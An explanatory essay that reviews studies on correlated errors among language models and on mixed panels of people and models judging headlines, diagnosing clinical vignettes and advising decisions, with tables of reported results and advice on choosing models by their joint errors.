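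In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models played a game in which they had to give different answers from one another. Two copies of the same model matched 27% of the time, compared with 9% for random pairs of models. The models were capable of more variety, because when the researchers asked them to list as many valid answers as they could, up to 100, the agreement rates calculated from the lists were only 4% for copies of the same model and 3% for random pairs. The game had no correct answer, so it measures variety rather than error correlation.

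Changing a model's settings may not make its output much more varied. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wu and others in which the programs a model wrote varied less than those in its training data. Neither different prompts nor more random sampling fixed this, and the problem was worse in models trained on human feedback.

Personas can add human biases instead of removing them. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) describes an experiment by Chuang and colleagues in which models playing political partisans reproduced partisan biases, though their beliefs became more accurate after they discussed the questions. A persona changes how a model uses its knowledge but doesn't give it new evidence. None of these studies measured error correlation for personas and for different model families on the same questions, which a fair comparison would require.

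### Mixed groups judging headlines

Abels and Lenaerts tested groups of people, groups of models and mixed groups on news headlines about age, ethnicity and gender. Half of the headlines were genuine. In the rest, the researchers had swapped the demographic groups, so a headline about men being better off than women became one about women being better off than men. The researchers used ratings from an earlier study, in which people judged how likely each headline was to be genuine, and had 18 models do the same task.

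To compare errors, the researchers used the Q-statistic. If *a* is the number of cases that two judges both get right, *d* the number both get wrong, and *b* and *c* the numbers that only one gets right, then

Q = (*ad* − *bc*)/(*ad* + *bc*).

Q averaged 0.855 between models and 0.387 between people, so the models' errors were much more alike than the people's. Both values are larger than the equivalent phi would be. In the earlier example of a person and a model, phi is 0.49 and Q is 0.86.

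The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight. The last two columns use weights fitted to other headlines with known answers, either one weight per member or a separate weight for each topic.

| Group | Simple average | One weight each | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Models chosen at random | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| People and models chosen at random | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
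| Models with the best exam scores | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and models with the best exam scores | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

Individual people were right 55% of the time, barely above chance, but replacing some of the strongest models with randomly chosen people improved the group under every method. When the weights varied by topic, a group of people beat a group of randomly chosen models, because different people were good at different topics.

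The simple averages are less impressive against the best model than against a typical one. GPT-4o alone scored 72.1%, more than any group that used a simple average. An organisation with no record of who was good at what would have gained nothing over GPT-4o by mixing people and models this way.

Averaging also left shared biases in place. On genuine headlines about ethnicity, people rated good news about white people 0.17 more likely than good news about Black people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.24 for the average of eight models and 0.21 for mixed groups. Weighting members by topic cut the mixed groups' gap to 0.05, because it gave more influence to members whose past answers were right.

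When Abels and Lenaerts tested models on altered headlines, only a minority had a statistically significant gender bias, but the average of all the models did. The average's bias, 0.11 in favour of women, was no larger than a typical model's. Averaging had removed the noise that made the bias hard to detect in single models. The researchers warn that averaging can make bias worse, and a bias of the same size may do more damage in a group because it pushes decisions in the same direction more consistently.

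### Mixed groups diagnosing patients

Unlike a yes-or-no question, a diagnosis has thousands of possible answers, so wrong ones can scatter while right ones coincide.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined the answers of 3,669 physicians and five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians had made 40,762 ranked lists of diagnoses for 2,133 written cases, and each model listed its five most likely diagnoses for the same cases. Software matched different names for the same disease. Each list then gave a diagnosis 1 point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the accuracy of the physician or model that made the list.

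Suppose two physicians and a model have equal weights, and each ranks the correct diagnosis second, behind a different wrong one. Each wrong diagnosis earns 1 point and the correct one earns 1.5, so the group chooses the correct diagnosis even though no member ranked it first. If two members rank the same wrong diagnosis first, that diagnosis earns 2 points and the group chooses it instead.

When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they rarely chose the same one, and did so less often than two models did. Groups that mixed physicians and models outperformed individual physicians, single models, groups of physicians and groups of models. The main measure was whether the correct diagnosis was the group's first choice or among its top three or top five. Replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models also improved accuracy.

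Overlap between the lists limits the gain. The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and individual physicians did so in 49%. Based on the published figures, both missed it in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent (a phi of about 0.31). At least one of the two lists therefore contained the correct diagnosis in 76% of cases, 10 points more than the model's list alone. The actual gain in top-five accuracy must be smaller, because the combined list also has only five places. Groups of five physicians missed the diagnosis in 22% of cases, and adding the best model could have raised their accuracy by at most about 7 points.

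Mixing models without people also helped, but less than some comparisons suggest. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) found that single models included the correct diagnosis in their top five 59.0% of the time on average, compared with 78.0% for four models combined. The paper's other averages imply that GPT-4 alone scored about 72%, so the combination gained about 6 points over the best model, compared with 19 over the average one. Zöller and colleagues found that all five of their models combined beat the best single model on top-five accuracy but only matched it on the first choice.

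Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper bound for real practice, because editors had chosen the cases partly for their teaching value. The best models also gained least from adding physicians, so today's much stronger models would probably gain less. The physicians worked alone and saw neither a model's answer nor the group's, so the study doesn't show how they would have responded to either.

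### Showing people a panel of advisers

People who see several models' answers may gain from the extra evidence, or may just follow the majority. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 people each made 50 predictions about one of three outcomes: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet the other person again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were decision trees, simple models that ask a series of yes-or-no questions, and each AI was right on exactly 70% of the cases. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for their advice.

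People were right 64% of the time before seeing advice. On the income task, their final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, the median rose from 64% to 68%. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on either task, and panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task. People did not consistently rely more on advice from larger panels.

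Agreement within the panel mattered much more than its size. The table shows what people with three advisers did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a correct majority, 3–0 | Switched to a correct majority, 2–1 | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, 3–0 | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
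| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenter made people more independent, which helped when the majority was wrong but hurt when it was right. In panels of five, people who disagreed with the majority about whether someone would reoffend switched to its answer 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous, 38% when it split 4–1 and 21% when it split 3–2.

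After a 3–2 split, people became less confident and no more accurate. The researchers attribute this to confusion and too much information. A simpler explanation is that a nearly even split provides little evidence for either answer, so lower confidence is appropriate. The researchers also didn't assign the splits at random. Panels were unanimous on cases where the evidence was clearer to the AIs, so some of the differences may come from the cases rather than the dissent.

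In a second study, giving the three advisers faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

The advisers all came from one method trained on the same data, with random variations, and none was a language model making its own prediction. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a panel's agreement, but not how much they would gain from a panel of different language models.

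### Showing the disagreement or one answer

A unanimous answer from a panel of models is less informative when their errors are correlated. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are right 98% of the time when all three agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6 because they all fail on the same hard cases, a unanimous answer is right only 84% of the time. People who ignore this correlation will be far too confident in unanimous answers. A company could create the same false confidence by running one model under three names.

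This is a reason to combine the models' answers before anyone sees them. *More Isn't Always Better* also cites earlier research in which averaging several pieces of advice, or taking a vote, usually worked better than letting people choose among them. But people who see only the combined answer lose a useful warning, because they can't tell an easy case from one that split the models 3–2.

A reasonable compromise is to show one combined answer with a probability based on past cases where the models split the same way. For the three correlated models above, the display would show 84% when all three agreed, which already allows for their shared errors. People could still open the individual arguments, including the minority's. Nobody in the panel experiment saw a combined answer, so this design's benefit is untested.

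A better display would not make people accept correct advice. With three advisers, people adopted the answer of a correct 2–1 majority in fewer than half of disagreements, and Berger and colleagues found that people similarly resisted a single adviser. Zöller and colleagues suggest calling in another physician when the first disagrees with a group of models, which is similar to the second-person tie-break.

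### Choosing models by their joint errors

To choose models for a panel, a developer needs past cases with known answers, people's unaided judgements and each candidate model's answers. Suppose a person and model A decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and the developer wants to add either model B, which is right on 80 of 100 cases, or model C, which is right on 74.

| Who is right already | Cases | B is right | C is right |
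|---|---|---|---|
| Both the person and A | 63 | 60 | 48 |
| Only the person | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Only A | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 13 | 3 | 5 |

The vote is right on the first 63 cases whichever model joins. On the next 24, the new model breaks the tie, so the group gets 80 cases right in total with B and 84 with C. B is more accurate alone but repeats most of A's mistakes. Neither model can change the result in the last 13 cases, because the person and A outvote it, but C would disagree with them in 5 of those cases and B in only 3.

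The weights Zöller and colleagues used reward the same quality. After each correct answer, a member's weight rises by the share of the group that was wrong. In a group of six, a member gains 5/6 for being the only one to get a case right and nothing if everyone gets it right.

But low correlation can't compensate for poor models. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, employers using the latest models from five companies hired better candidates than employers using a random mix of models, even though the latest models' errors were more alike. Among employers that used models, those who all used the same randomly chosen one did worst. Abels and Lenaerts also got better results from mixed groups when they chose models with high exam scores. A developer could start with the most accurate models and use joint errors to choose among them.

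Having another model mark the candidates' answers when the correct ones are unknown hides the errors a developer is looking for, because the marker will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues describe a case in which a large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as right on 71% of questions and a Llama model as right on 67%. On multiple-choice versions with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

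Twenty candidate models make 1,140 different panels of three, and with only 100 past cases to compare them on, some will look good by luck. A developer should therefore choose the panel on one set of cases, test it on another, and repeat the test whenever a company updates one of the models.
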